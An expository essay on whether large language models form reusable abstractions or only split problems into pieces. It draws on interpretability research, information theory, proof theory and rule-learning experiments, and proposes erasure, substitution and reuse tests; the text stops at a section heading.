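# Do language models abstract, or do they only divide a problem into manageable pieces?

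## How a language model works through a long problem, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text a fragment at a time. Before it answers a hard question, it usually writes out long working, with sub-steps, partial results and corrections. People disagree about how to interpret this working. Some hold that the model abstracts, which means that it turns detailed work into something shorter that keeps what later work needs, and then goes on without the detail. Others hold that it only segments, which means that it cuts a long problem into manageable pieces and deals with them one at a time, without ever forming a general result. No single text started the disagreement. The evidence is spread across research on the inner workings of models, long tasks and puzzle benchmarks, and much of it comes from researchers who were studying related questions.

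### Tokens, layers and context

The text that a model handles comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. At every step the model takes the tokens so far and computes how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next one. The surrounding program picks a token on the strength of those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

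S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the sequence of tokens after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". One-word replies and long proofs come out of the same loop.

In each round, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, partly by using information from the vectors of earlier tokens, an operation called attention. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Attention uses two further vectors, a key and a value, which each layer computes from the hidden state. The software stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them every round. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much computation one round can do. If a problem needs more, the model has to spread the work over many rounds and carry its intermediate results from one round to the next.

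A model's intermediate results survive mainly as text. The working it writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and Levy and colleagues explain its role with an analogy. A person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and their memory goes blank every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would write down partial results, would often do several calculations in their head and record only the last, and might use abbreviations that a visitor wouldn't understand. The words on the board correspond to tokens, and the ten seconds correspond to the limited work the model can do in one round.

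A language model's context is the tokens it can attend to when it produces the next one. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that input and output share, and long jobs run into that limit. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model runs inside a harness, the software that controls which text goes into the model, what stays in the context and which tools the model can use. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of such calls. Once the number of tokens passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. In an early version the replacement was a prose summary; the current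 one includes an encrypted item that users cannot read.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

A person or a machine can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in blocks of ten. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, those from 11 to 20 to 155, and so on up to 955 for the last block. Adding each block's sum to a running total gives 55, then 210, then 465, and finally 5,050 after the tenth block.

A language model can also add the numbers from 1 to 100 by writing them in a row, with the same numbers backwards beneath them. Each of the 100 columns then adds up to 101, for a total of 10,100. That total counts each number twice, so the sum is 5,050. The same argument works for the numbers from 1 to any n and gives the formula n(n+1)/2. Anyone with that formula can add the numbers from 1 to 200 in one line and get 20,100.

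Adding in blocks is segmentation, and the partial total is a running state, the short record needed to continue that one task. The formula is a reusable result because it also works for other tasks. To find the sum from 1 to 73, for example, a solver with the formula computes 73 × 74 / 2 = 2,701, while a solver that has kept only the final total of 5,050 must start again or subtract the numbers from 74 to 100 one by one.

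The partial total is still a small compression. After two blocks, the number 210 stands for twenty numbers. It doesn't record which numbers they were or how many, and any other batch with the same sum would have left the same record, but it is all the solver needs from those blocks to finish the sum. Levy and colleagues say that computational states in general are forward-looking, and that different computations can lead to the same one. Carrying a total therefore already meets part of the description of abstraction, but it doesn't reach beyond the task at hand. Other cases fall in between. A solver that has done three blocks may find that each exceeds the last by 100, and can then write down the other seven block sums without adding their members. That regularity does more than a partial total but less than the formula, so it would be odd to insist that a model must fall wholly on one side.

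Some tasks can be solved only by keeping a running state. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned random integers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the values and add them to a running sum. Because the values are random, no formula can shorten the work. A model that does well here can carry a state over many steps, but the task doesn't test whether it would find a formula where one exists.

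### Why a correct answer does not settle it

Both routes through the example end at 5,050. A model may also reproduce that number from its training data, because the sum is common in textbooks. The answer alone therefore doesn't show which of the three routes the model took.

The same difficulty appears in experiments. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked for both the new grid and the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as code numbers, produced the correct grid but gave a different rule: find the numbers that occur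 least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. When the puzzles were given as text, OpenAI's o3 produced about as many correct grids as people did, but about 27% of its correct grids were based on a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. The models are also no longer recent. A stated rule may differ from the one that produced the grid, although the two agreed in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. Even with these limitations, a right answer does not establish that the solver used the right rule.

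Testing each puzzle on more grids helps somewhat to show whether a model has found the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each, and tried them on models whose weights anyone can download. The best model got about 63% of grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver that has the rule should get all ten right apart from slips, though a slip in a single cell is enough to make a grid wrong. The gap is therefore a reason to suspect that models solved some grids without the rule, but it doesn't measure how often they lacked it.

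A chain of thought may not reveal the method a model used. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One program can compute the numbers one at a time and print each. Another can compute two at a time and print only every second one, and a third can add 10 to each number before printing it and subtract the 10 before the next step. All three reach 42, and the printed numbers do not determine how it was calculated. Similarly, a model could print ten partial totals that it had obtained from the formula, or recall the answer and print the formula without having used it.

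Even for a single addition, a model's answer may not show how the model reached it. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, some components of a model approximate the size of the sum while others compute properties such as whether it is odd or even. This differs from the column addition pupils learn. To find out which method a model used, an experimenter has to intervene by deleting the working, altering the conclusion the model supposedly reached, or setting a new problem on which that conclusion would help.

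### Four places where compression could occur

A compressed result has to sit somewhere. Models offer four places for it, and they differ in how long the result lasts.

A language model's most durable store of what it has learned is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how models such as Claude learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, without programmers writing them in. Any current model has almost certainly learned the formula n(n+1)/2 this way. A model that uses it to add the numbers from 1 to 100 may therefore be using an abstraction that people made long ago and that training passed on. Whether a model can form a new abstraction is a harder question, and such a well-known sum is a poor test of it.

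Hidden states are much shorter-lived. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that compact, rule-like representations form mostly in the middle layers, while the outer layers do more to preserve information and pass it along. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a representation can replace the text it came from. They gave 26 models descriptions of programming tasks, each followed by the same neutral text. After the models had processed the whole prompt, they blocked all access to the description. The strongest coding models still wrote many programs that passed every test, so the KV cache entries for the neutral text must have held the information the models needed.

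This is compatible with the claim by Levy and colleagues that the KV cache carries nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. The cache entries hold a processed form of the task, which the model could compute only while the task description was available. If someone deleted both the description and the cache, the model could not recover the task from the neutral text alone. Good prediction also does not guarantee that a model has a usable processed form of the task. Christensen and colleagues trained two small models on artificial data until the models predicted equally well. The team then tried to make each model carry out a chosen function in a chosen artificial language by adding separately prepared changes to its internal state. This worked in 99% of trials with one model and 9% with the other.

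The written context holds the chain of thought, including any partial total or formula the model has put into words, and the summaries produced by compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. According to the guide, an overly aggressive summary can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. This problem hardly arises with a partial total, because anyone adding numbers knows in advance what the rest of the sum will require, whereas nobody working on a large piece of software knows in advance everything the remaining work will require.

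Finally, a harness can let a model store notes outside the context and read them back later, even in another session. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uses Claude to play the video game *Pokémon*. Its notes include tallies, such as how many steps it has spent training one creature and how many levels that creature has gained, and records of which attacks work best against which opponents. The training tally tracks current progress and has no use once the training ends, but the notes on attacks can help in every later fight of the same sort. A notes file alone therefore doesn't show whether the model abstracts, and someone has to check what the file contains and whether later work uses it.

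A model might abstract in one of these places and only keep track of the pieces of a problem in another. For example, a finding about middle layers does not show that a coding agent carries lessons from one project to the next. An agent with poor notes may still have formed a good rule while working on a single puzzle.

### What depends on the answer

One practical question is how far a model can carry long work. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, and no error ever gets repaired, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha and colleagues turn this round to find the length H at which the chance of success has fallen to one half:

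H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model can take about 69 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. At 99.9%, it can take about 693. Small gains in reliability can therefore let a model solve much longer problems by dividing them into pieces, without finding a general result. This calculation assumes constant accuracy, but in the paper's experiments that assumption failed for models that answered without written working, which made more errors after earlier errors had accumulated in the context. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the version of the same model that reasons in text first, completed more than a hundred.

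A reusable result also helps by removing steps. The formula replaces a hundred additions, or ten blocks, with one multiplication and one division, and it takes up almost no context. Saving context matters because a model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the context grows, which Anthropic calls context rot in its guide. In *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything*, a short, informal blog post, Nielsen expresses the sceptic's intuition that with a language model one keeps adding information until a solution comes out, whereas a person simplifies a mental model until less information is enough. He concedes that the comparison may be false. Compaction and the formula are both reasons to think it is at least incomplete, though neither shows that a model simplifies unaided.

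Everyone can agree that language models divide problems up. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists the kinds of sentence that recur in reasoning text, including sentences that split a task into smaller, ordered sub-steps. The disagreement is over whether this produces anything more general, which matters most for problems unlike those in the training data, where a model cannot rely on a result people have already worked out. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) frames the question as whether models match memorised associations or build new representations while solving a problem. It studies Mystery BlocksWorld, a version of a block-stacking puzzle that keeps the structure but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. Models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length have near-zero accuracy on it. The paper's hypothesis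 is that reasoning models do better because they revise their internal representations of the substituted words as they work, until these reflect the words' roles in the puzzle rather than their everyday meanings.

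## Abstraction defined as compression, and three tests that follow

An abstraction is shorter than the work it replaces and keeps what later work needs. Both "shorter" and "what later work needs" are too vague to test. Statistics and information theory offer several exact versions, but these conflict even in simple cases. For example, a running total is an ideal compression under one version and hardly worth defining under another.

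### Keeping everything that matters

Suppose someone reads out 1,000 random digits and then asks for the last digit of their sum. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so a full transcript takes about 3,322 bits. But a listener only needs to remember the last digit of the running sum, which takes about 3.32 bits. If that digit is 7 and the next digit read out is 5, the new sum ends in 2, whatever came before.

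Statisticians call such a record a sufficient statistic. If X is the full data, Y the quantity of interest and T(X) a summary of the data, then T is sufficient when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | T(X))

In words, anyone who has the summary would make the same prediction of Y after seeing the full data. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so that it contains nothing superfluous. The full sum of the 1,000 digits is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because the listener can get the sum's last digit from the sum but can't get the sum from its last digit. Recording the full sum takes about 8.6 bits on average.

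The right summary depends on the question. One bit is enough to tell a listener whether the sum is even. The last digit of the sum doesn't help a listener who wants to know which digit came up most often, because that requires a tally for each digit. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) likewise describes abstraction as reducing the information in a thing until only what is relevant to a particular purpose remains. A chair's colour and material are irrelevant to someone who wants to sit down, but they matter to someone furnishing a room.

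The last digit of the running sum is a running state, while the reusable result is the rule that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. A listener who knows the rule can ignore the tens column in any such question instead of carrying the whole sum. Sufficiency is a property of the record, so even a perfect record does not show whether the listener discovered the rule, learned it at school or followed an instruction.

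### Trading detail against accuracy

Many useful summaries do lose something relevant. The word "blue" doesn't identify a shade. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, covers such cases. In the form that Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give it, the aim is to minimise

I(X; X̂) + λ E[d(X, X̂)]

Here X̂ is the compressed version of X, d measures how much the two differ, E is the average, and λ is the weight given to error. I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Whoever applies the theory has to choose d, which determines what counts as an error.

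The information bottleneck replaces d with a variable that the record should help to predict. The aim is to minimise

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

X is the detailed material, Z is the shorter record, and Y is what is needed for later work. I(X;Z) is the amount of detail the record retains, which should be low. I(Z;Y) is the amount of information the record contains about Y, which should be high. The number β is the most bits we would add to the record to gain one bit about Y.

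With β = 2, a record's score is the number of bits it stores minus twice the number of bits it gives about Y, and lower is better. A full transcript of the 1,000 digits stores 3,322 bits and gives 3.32 bits about Y, so it scores about 3,315. The complete sum scores about 2, and keeping nothing scores 0. Recording only whether the sum is even scores 1 − 2 = −1. Recording only the sum's last digit scores 3.32 − 6.64 = −3.32, the lowest possible score. If β is below 1, storing a bit about Y raises the score more than the information lowers it, so it is best to keep nothing. As β grows, the best record keeps more of the information relevant to Y and approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

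Colour words show the same trade-off in human language. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used data on American English and the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. In the paper's model, a speaker has a chip in mind and picks a word, and a listener infers the colour from the word. Each chip stands for a small range of similar colours, because people can't reliably tell neighbouring shades apart. The chip in mind corresponds to X, the word to Z and the colour to Y. The best possible language has a single colour word when β is 1 or below, gains new categories in sudden steps as β rises, and has a separate word for every chip as β grows without limit.

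For each language, the team found the β at which the language came closest to the optimum and measured the remaining gap. The average gap was 0.18 on languages left out when fitting the model, compared with 0.70 for a rival model that measures complexity by counting common colour terms. The freedom to choose β does not explain the difference, because the gap was still 0.18 when the team compared each language with the best system of equal complexity, as the rival model does. However, the model also relies on an estimate, derived from the naming data, of how often speakers want to talk about each colour. The languages are close to optimal if that estimate is right. The same group's peer-reviewed paper, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), also reports near-optimal compression across languages.

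Efficient compression can appear without being a goal. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks reached much the same balance of accuracy and complexity as human languages. This efficiency depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, trace the efficiency to simulated learners both learning a naming system from one another and communicating with it. Efficient compression inside a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the model had formed a concept and used it.

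Mutual information also doesn't measure how useful a formula is. The value of n determines the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, so the formula n(n+1)/2 adds no information in Shannon's sense. The formula saves work, which has to be measured by counting symbols or steps.

### What a reusable result costs

The principle of minimum description length does count symbols. Among rival hypotheses, it favours the one with the smallest value of

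L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis when written out and L(D | H) is the length of the data when written with its help. A rule is worth having only if it shortens the data by more than its own length.

The same accounting works for tokens. If a stretch of reasoning takes L tokens and a solver writes it out k times, the cost is kL. If the solver writes it once and afterwards refers to it by a name of r tokens, the cost is L + kr. With L = 40 and r = 4, the costs are:

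| Uses (k) | Written out each time (kL) | Defined once and named (L + kr) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 80 | 48 |
| 10 | 400 | 80 |

Naming a result shortens the text once the number of uses, k, is greater than L/(L − r), which is about 1.1 here. Two uses are enough whenever the name is less than half as long as the result. A running total doesn't reach that threshold, because the solver uses it once, in the next addition, and then overwrites it. It keeps the context short, but defining a name for it would add length. The summation formula saves more than the table suggests, because the working it replaces differs from one sum to the next.

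### Lemmas, and the price of doing without them

Logicians have studied this saving for almost a century in the form of lemmas, which a prover establishes once and then cites. Gerhard Gentzen's proof systems of the 1930s include a rule called cut, which lets a prover derive a statement A, use A as an assumption in deriving C, and conclude C without mentioning A again. Gentzen showed how to rewrite any proof in these systems without cuts, so lemmas are dispensable in principle.

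*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how much longer a proof can become without cuts. In everyday terms, the task is to prove that someone at the foot of a ladder, who can always climb from one rung to the next, can reach rung 1,024. A proof without cuts has to apply the climbing rule 1,024 times. With cuts, the prover first shows that from any rung one can climb two, then uses that lemma twice to show that one can climb four, and reaches 1,024 after ten doublings. To reach rung 2ⁿ, the proof without cuts needs 2ⁿ applications of the rule, while the number of steps in the proof with cuts grows only in proportion to n. The proof uses each lemma just twice, but the savings multiply because each lemma builds on the one before.

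Whether a lemma can be reused depends on how it is worded. "From the ground, one can reach rung two" is true, but it only records a running state, so it doesn't help anyone get from rung two to rung four. "From any rung, one can climb two" is a reusable result because it applies both at the ground and at rung two. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, an introduction to cut elimination, explains that a lemma saves work by allowing repeated substitutions into the same piece of reasoning.

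The ladder is a mild case. Richard Statman, in *Lower Bounds on Herbrand's Theorem* (1979), and V. P. Orevkov a few years later found families of theorems for which removing cuts enlarges the proofs far more. According to *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026), an elementary function bounds the size of the proofs with cuts, but none bounds the size of the smallest proofs without them. An elementary function can stack exponentials only to a fixed height, as in 2 to the power 2 to the power n, and in these families the height keeps growing. A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits. The philosopher George Boolos gave a practical reason to keep cuts in *Don't eliminate cut* (1984). According to Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Boolos described an inference that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas, but whose proof without them would not fit into the physical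 universe.

Ordinary mathematics is much less dramatic, at least inside single proofs. Aryal measured intermediate claims in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs by human contributors, and in a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. He works out when a claim pays for its name. If its proof has size |p| and the author uses it u times, naming it saves space when

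(u − 1) · |p| > u + 1

This is the same token calculation, with a name of length one and one extra symbol for the definition. A claim with one use can never satisfy the inequality, and 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib's proofs have exactly one use. These claims segment the argument into stages that a reader can follow. In the OpenAI sample, 82% of intermediate claims had exactly one use. Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs in that sample longer, compared with 13% in mathlib.

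Aryal also estimated how much repetition each proof contained and how much of it the author had removed by naming things. Human authors in mathlib removed 73% of the repetition that could be removed, compared with 31% in the AI-written proofs. Some of this gap comes from automated tools that write long stretches of proof whose inner parts no author can name. Among proofs that used no such tools, the figures were 86% and 55%. Contributors to mathlib also review and shorten one another's proofs, but human research projects without that editing still reached 82% on the same restricted comparison. So the AI-written proofs do seem to repeat things that could be stated once. However, the measure covers only exact repetition. It doesn't count the reuse of a lemma like "from any rung, one can climb two" at different rungs, so the figures are weak evidence about general results.

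The large savings in mathematics come from results that are reused beyond the proof in which they first appeared. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, expanded the entries of mathlib until only primitive terms remained, and the longest came to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. The expanded length grew exponentially with the number of layers of definitions beneath an entry, while the written length stayed roughly constant. They compare this with place notation for numbers, where "1,000" stands for a thousand strokes and each further digit multiplies the range by ten. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that even machines a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs of that length written out in full. Dividing such a proof into pieces would still leave all the pieces to get through, so a solver in deep mathematics has to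 use abstractions, though people may have supplied all of them.

Aryal's result also changed when he treated each project's own lemmas as the intermediate claims. He found no significant difference between mathlib and the AI-written projects in how much the lemmas saved.

### What a short description leaves out

An abstraction has to be usable in its short form. A compressed computer file is short and loses nothing, but it doesn't qualify because nobody can reason with it until they have unpacked it. Hetzl and colleagues make the same point about proofs, noting that a general-purpose compression program can shrink a proof, but the output is no longer a proof.

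The shortest record may also be too crude. Genewein and Braun describe a decision-maker who faces two tasks. One action scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. If telling the tasks apart takes little effort, the decision-maker picks the right action each time and averages 1. If it takes enough effort, the best policy is to choose the compromise every time. Genewein and Braun call this maximal abstraction, since both tasks now get the same response. The policy is sensible for someone with limited capacity, but a language model that ignored the details of every problem would also meet this definition. Shani and colleagues likewise report that language models compress word categories more tightly than people do and miss distinctions that people make, so tighter compression is not always better.

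A further difficulty is that a solver can measure what a result would have saved so far, but its value depends on problems that haven't arrived. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, state the difference for a learner that writes programs and can store parts of them as helpers for later use. The usual score for a set of helpers H, given a set P of finished programs, is

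CU(H, P) = Σ |h| · occ(h, P)

where the sum runs over the helpers h in H, |h| is the size of a helper, and occ(h, P) is the number of programs that contain it (counted so that helpers inside other helpers don't count twice). A learner that looks back picks the helpers with the highest score on past programs. A learner that looks ahead picks those with the highest expected score on past and future programs together, given the tasks it has seen.

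The two can lead to different choices. Suppose one 40-token helper appears in three past programs and will never appear again, while another of the same size appears in one past program and will probably appear in five more. If we count only past programs, they score 120 and 40. If we also count expected future programs, they score 120 and 240. In the team's experiments, people seem to choose the second way. Finding the best helper is hard even without uncertainty about the future. The team proves that a much simplified version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. A model may therefore be abstracting even if it misses the best abstraction.

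### Deriving the tests

Now let X be the detailed work on a problem, Z the conclusion a model has supposedly drawn from it, Y the rest of the same problem, and Y′ a later problem with different details. If Z is a sufficient statistic for Y, the model should do as well as before when an experimenter deletes X and keeps Z. This is the erasure test. A model could also pass it by ignoring Z and starting again from the question, so the substitution test replaces Z with a different conclusion and checks whether the later steps change as the replacement implies. Producing a reusable result is worthwhile only if the result is used again, so the reuse test gives the model Y′ and checks whether it uses Z there instead of working it out again.

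The sum from 1 to 100 is too well known for these tests. A better problem is to take a random table that sends each of ten letters to another letter, start at A, and find the letter reached after 1,000 moves. Suppose the moves run A, F, C, J, B, H and then back to A.

A solver that purely segments could write out the moves in batches and reread them whenever it needs its place. A solver with a running state would keep only a note such as "after 500 moves: C". A solver that abstracts would notice that the letters repeat every six moves. Since 1,000 divided by 6 leaves 4, it would count four moves on from A and answer B. It could then use the same cycle to find where 5,000 moves from J would lead. The remainder is 2, so the answer is H. The three ways of working predict different results:

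| | Pure segmentation | Segmentation with a running state | Full abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: delete the moves, keep any conclusion | Fails, or starts again from A | Continues from C and reaches B | Uses the cycle and reaches B |
| Substitution: alter the conclusion | Little change, since later steps rely on the written moves | Follows the altered letter | Follows the altered cycle |
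| Reuse: 5,000 moves from J | Works through all the moves | Works through all the moves | Divides by 6 and counts two moves |

The erasure and substitution tests distinguish pure segmentation from a running state or an abstraction, but they cannot distinguish those two from each other. If the experimenter changes the note to "after 500 moves: F", the solver that relies on it will end at J instead of B. If the experimenter swaps J and B in the recorded cycle, the solver that relies on the cycle will also end at J. Both solvers have a short record and can do without the moves, and for both, changing the record changes the answer. Only the reuse test separates them, because the note "after 500 moves: C" does not help a solver starting from J.

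Even the cycle, which is enough to answer any question about those six letters under that table, can't be used for another table. Looking for a cycle works for every table, but a current model has very probably learned that method in training. A reuse test therefore shows that a result carries over to problems as different from the old one as those tested, and the experimenter has to say how different those are.

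### What can spoil each test

A model may pass the erasure test without having compressed anything. It can recompute the answer from the original question or recall it from training. Random tables rule out recall, and counting the tokens the model writes after the deletion helps detect recomputation. If the pieces of a problem don't depend on one another, a model that only segments the problem also passes, because it no longer needs the finished pieces. The supposed conclusion may also be a lightly edited copy of the work, so the experimenter has to check its length. If the KV cache is kept after the text is deleted, the cached states of later tokens may still contain information from the deleted text, as they did in the experiment by Christensen and colleagues. Running the model afresh on the shortened text avoids this problem.

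A failure can also mislead, because deleting text may leave a context unlike anything in the training data, which could itself disrupt the model. An experimenter can estimate this effect by deleting the same amount of irrelevant text. Shortening the context can also improve a model's recall of what remains, which may hide a real loss.

The main danger in the substitution test is that the model detects the change. If the moves are still in view, the model can check the altered note against them and correct it, so the note appears to have no influence even though the model would otherwise have relied on it. Deleting the moves before altering the note prevents this, but the model can still check an altered cycle while the table is in view. The opposite error is to mistake copying for use. A model that writes "F" after reading "F" may only have copied it, so the altered conclusion should imply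 an answer that differs from its own wording, as F implies J in the example. When the experimenter alters hidden states instead of text, the new vector may be one that the model never produces by itself, and any effect may be a malfunction. Inserting a state the model produced on another real problem is safer. The same information may also exist in several places, so changing one copy may have no effect.

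Reuse is the hardest to establish. The model may have known the result before the first problem, so a control group of runs has to attempt the second problem without seeing the first. The first problem might also help only by making the format familiar. Runs that begin with an unrelated problem of the same length can test for this. If the two problems overlap, even a running state carries over. For example, a solver who has added the numbers from 1 to 100 can start from 5,050 when asked to continue to 200. And if the full working on the first problem is still in the context, the model may imitate it step by step because the new problem looks similar, without having extracted anything from it.

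Combining the tests deals with that last possibility. The experimenter deletes the working from the first problem, keeps the conclusion, and sets a second problem that does not overlap with the first. In other runs, the model gets no conclusion or an altered one. If the true conclusion shortens the work on the second problem and the altered one leads to the wrong answer it implies, the model is using the conclusion on a new problem. The result counts as the model's own abstraction only if the model also wrote the conclusion itself, without a prompt telling it what to look for.

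A model that abstracts can still fail a test of reuse, so an experiment that finds no reuse has to rule out three other explanations. The result may be so short that deriving it again takes no more work than looking it up. The model may have had no indication that a second problem was coming, and so no reason to record anything general while solving the first. Or the result may have been lost because the second problem came in a new session, the harness had saved no notes, and the weights had not changed.

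## The case that language models abstract

The argument that language models abstract usually starts from their training. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. The training text contains far more distinct cases than the weights could store individually, so on this view, a model that predicts well across all of them must have learned what they have in common.

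### Why prediction might favour general rules

A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, and one for numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰. Column addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. A model with limited capacity that is trained on enough different addition problems will therefore predict the answers better with some general procedure than with a table, even if the procedure isn't the one pupils learn.

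The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that training a language model to predict the next token doesn't rule out abstraction. He says the common objection that a model only predicts the next token confuses the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The brain, he says, learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and a child learns addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. Similarly, prediction error shaped a model's weights, but the computation those weights carry out can take any form that predicts well.

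Alexander's example comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It could use a separate internal feature for each position, but a 100-character line would then need 100 features. A single value that rises with the count would take up much less of the model's capacity, but the model can't handle one value that precisely. According to Alexander, who calls his own explanation half-hearted, Claude uses six dimensions, in which the count traces out a helix, and compares counts by rotating such curves. Claude learned this compact code in training, without anyone designing it.

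Alexander's argument removes a reason for denying that models abstract, but it doesn't establish that they do. If the training objective doesn't determine the form of the computation, a model could also work mostly by looking things up. A model trained many times on the same sentence can predict it perfectly by memorising it, and one with few distinct examples and plenty of spare capacity gains little from learning a rule. The argument from capacity therefore supports only the claim that models should learn general rules when the training data are varied, and rely on stored cases or cruder shortcuts when they aren't.

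### Varying the data

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this claim by training small models from scratch on a single puzzle. Each prompt contained a complete example and an unfinished one. In "dog cat dog, sun tree", the third item repeats the first (the ABA rule), so the right continuation is "sun". In "dog cat cat, sun tree", the third item repeats the second (the ABB rule), so the right continuation is "tree". The actual prompts used four different arbitrary tokens each time, so no token indicated which rule applied.

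Memorising becomes less useful as the vocabulary grows. With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million training prompts cover 18% of them. With 10,000 tokens there are about 2 × 10¹⁶, and 2 million prompts cover one in ten billion. The rule also contains much less information than the example. With 10,000 tokens, each of the two words in an example carries about 13.3 bits, but a model needs only one bit from the example, whether it follows ABA or ABB, to finish the next one.

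To find out whether a model had formed that one bit, Li and Webb used a form of the substitution test. They averaged the model's internal state at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gave a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts, which gave e_B. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the state z at its third token to

z − e_A + e_B

at every layer. The tokens stayed the same. If the model represents the rule separately from the words, it should now answer as though the prompt followed ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does.

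Models trained on only 200 different prompts learned those prompts but failed on new ones, a sign of memorisation, and their flip rate was close to 0%. With 100,000 or more prompts, the flip rate was 100%. It also rose with vocabulary size, from 0% with 50 tokens to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the vocabulary kept at 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

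The models with 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctly, despite their flip rate of 5%. Li and Webb attribute this to a shortcut based on simple statistics of the tokens. A model can therefore generalise beyond its training examples without forming the rule, at least in a way this test detects. Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each model first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the models with small vocabularies far beyond that point, the flip rate rose sharply, so the shortcut was temporary in those models.

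In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made a shortcut available by training models with some tokens only in the A role and others only in the B role. A model could then answer without comparing tokens. For instance, it could learn that a third token from the A group means the answer is the first of the two query words. Models trained this way did almost perfectly on prompts that respected the fixed roles, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. When the researchers reversed the roles, models with a 100-token vocabulary failed, while models with larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

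The design of the network mattered much less. Current language models use a type of network called the transformer. Li and Webb removed several of its features that might help it represent rules. They also trained a plain network without attention, and its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. This fits the claim that varied data lead a learner towards general structure.

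A high flip rate is strong evidence, but a low one is harder to interpret, because averaging may miss a rule that a model represents differently for different words. Ordinary training text is also much less uniform than these data sets. It repeats some passages thousands of times and discusses other subjects in many different ways, so the same model may well memorise the repeated passages and form rules for the other subjects.

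### Three stages in a large model

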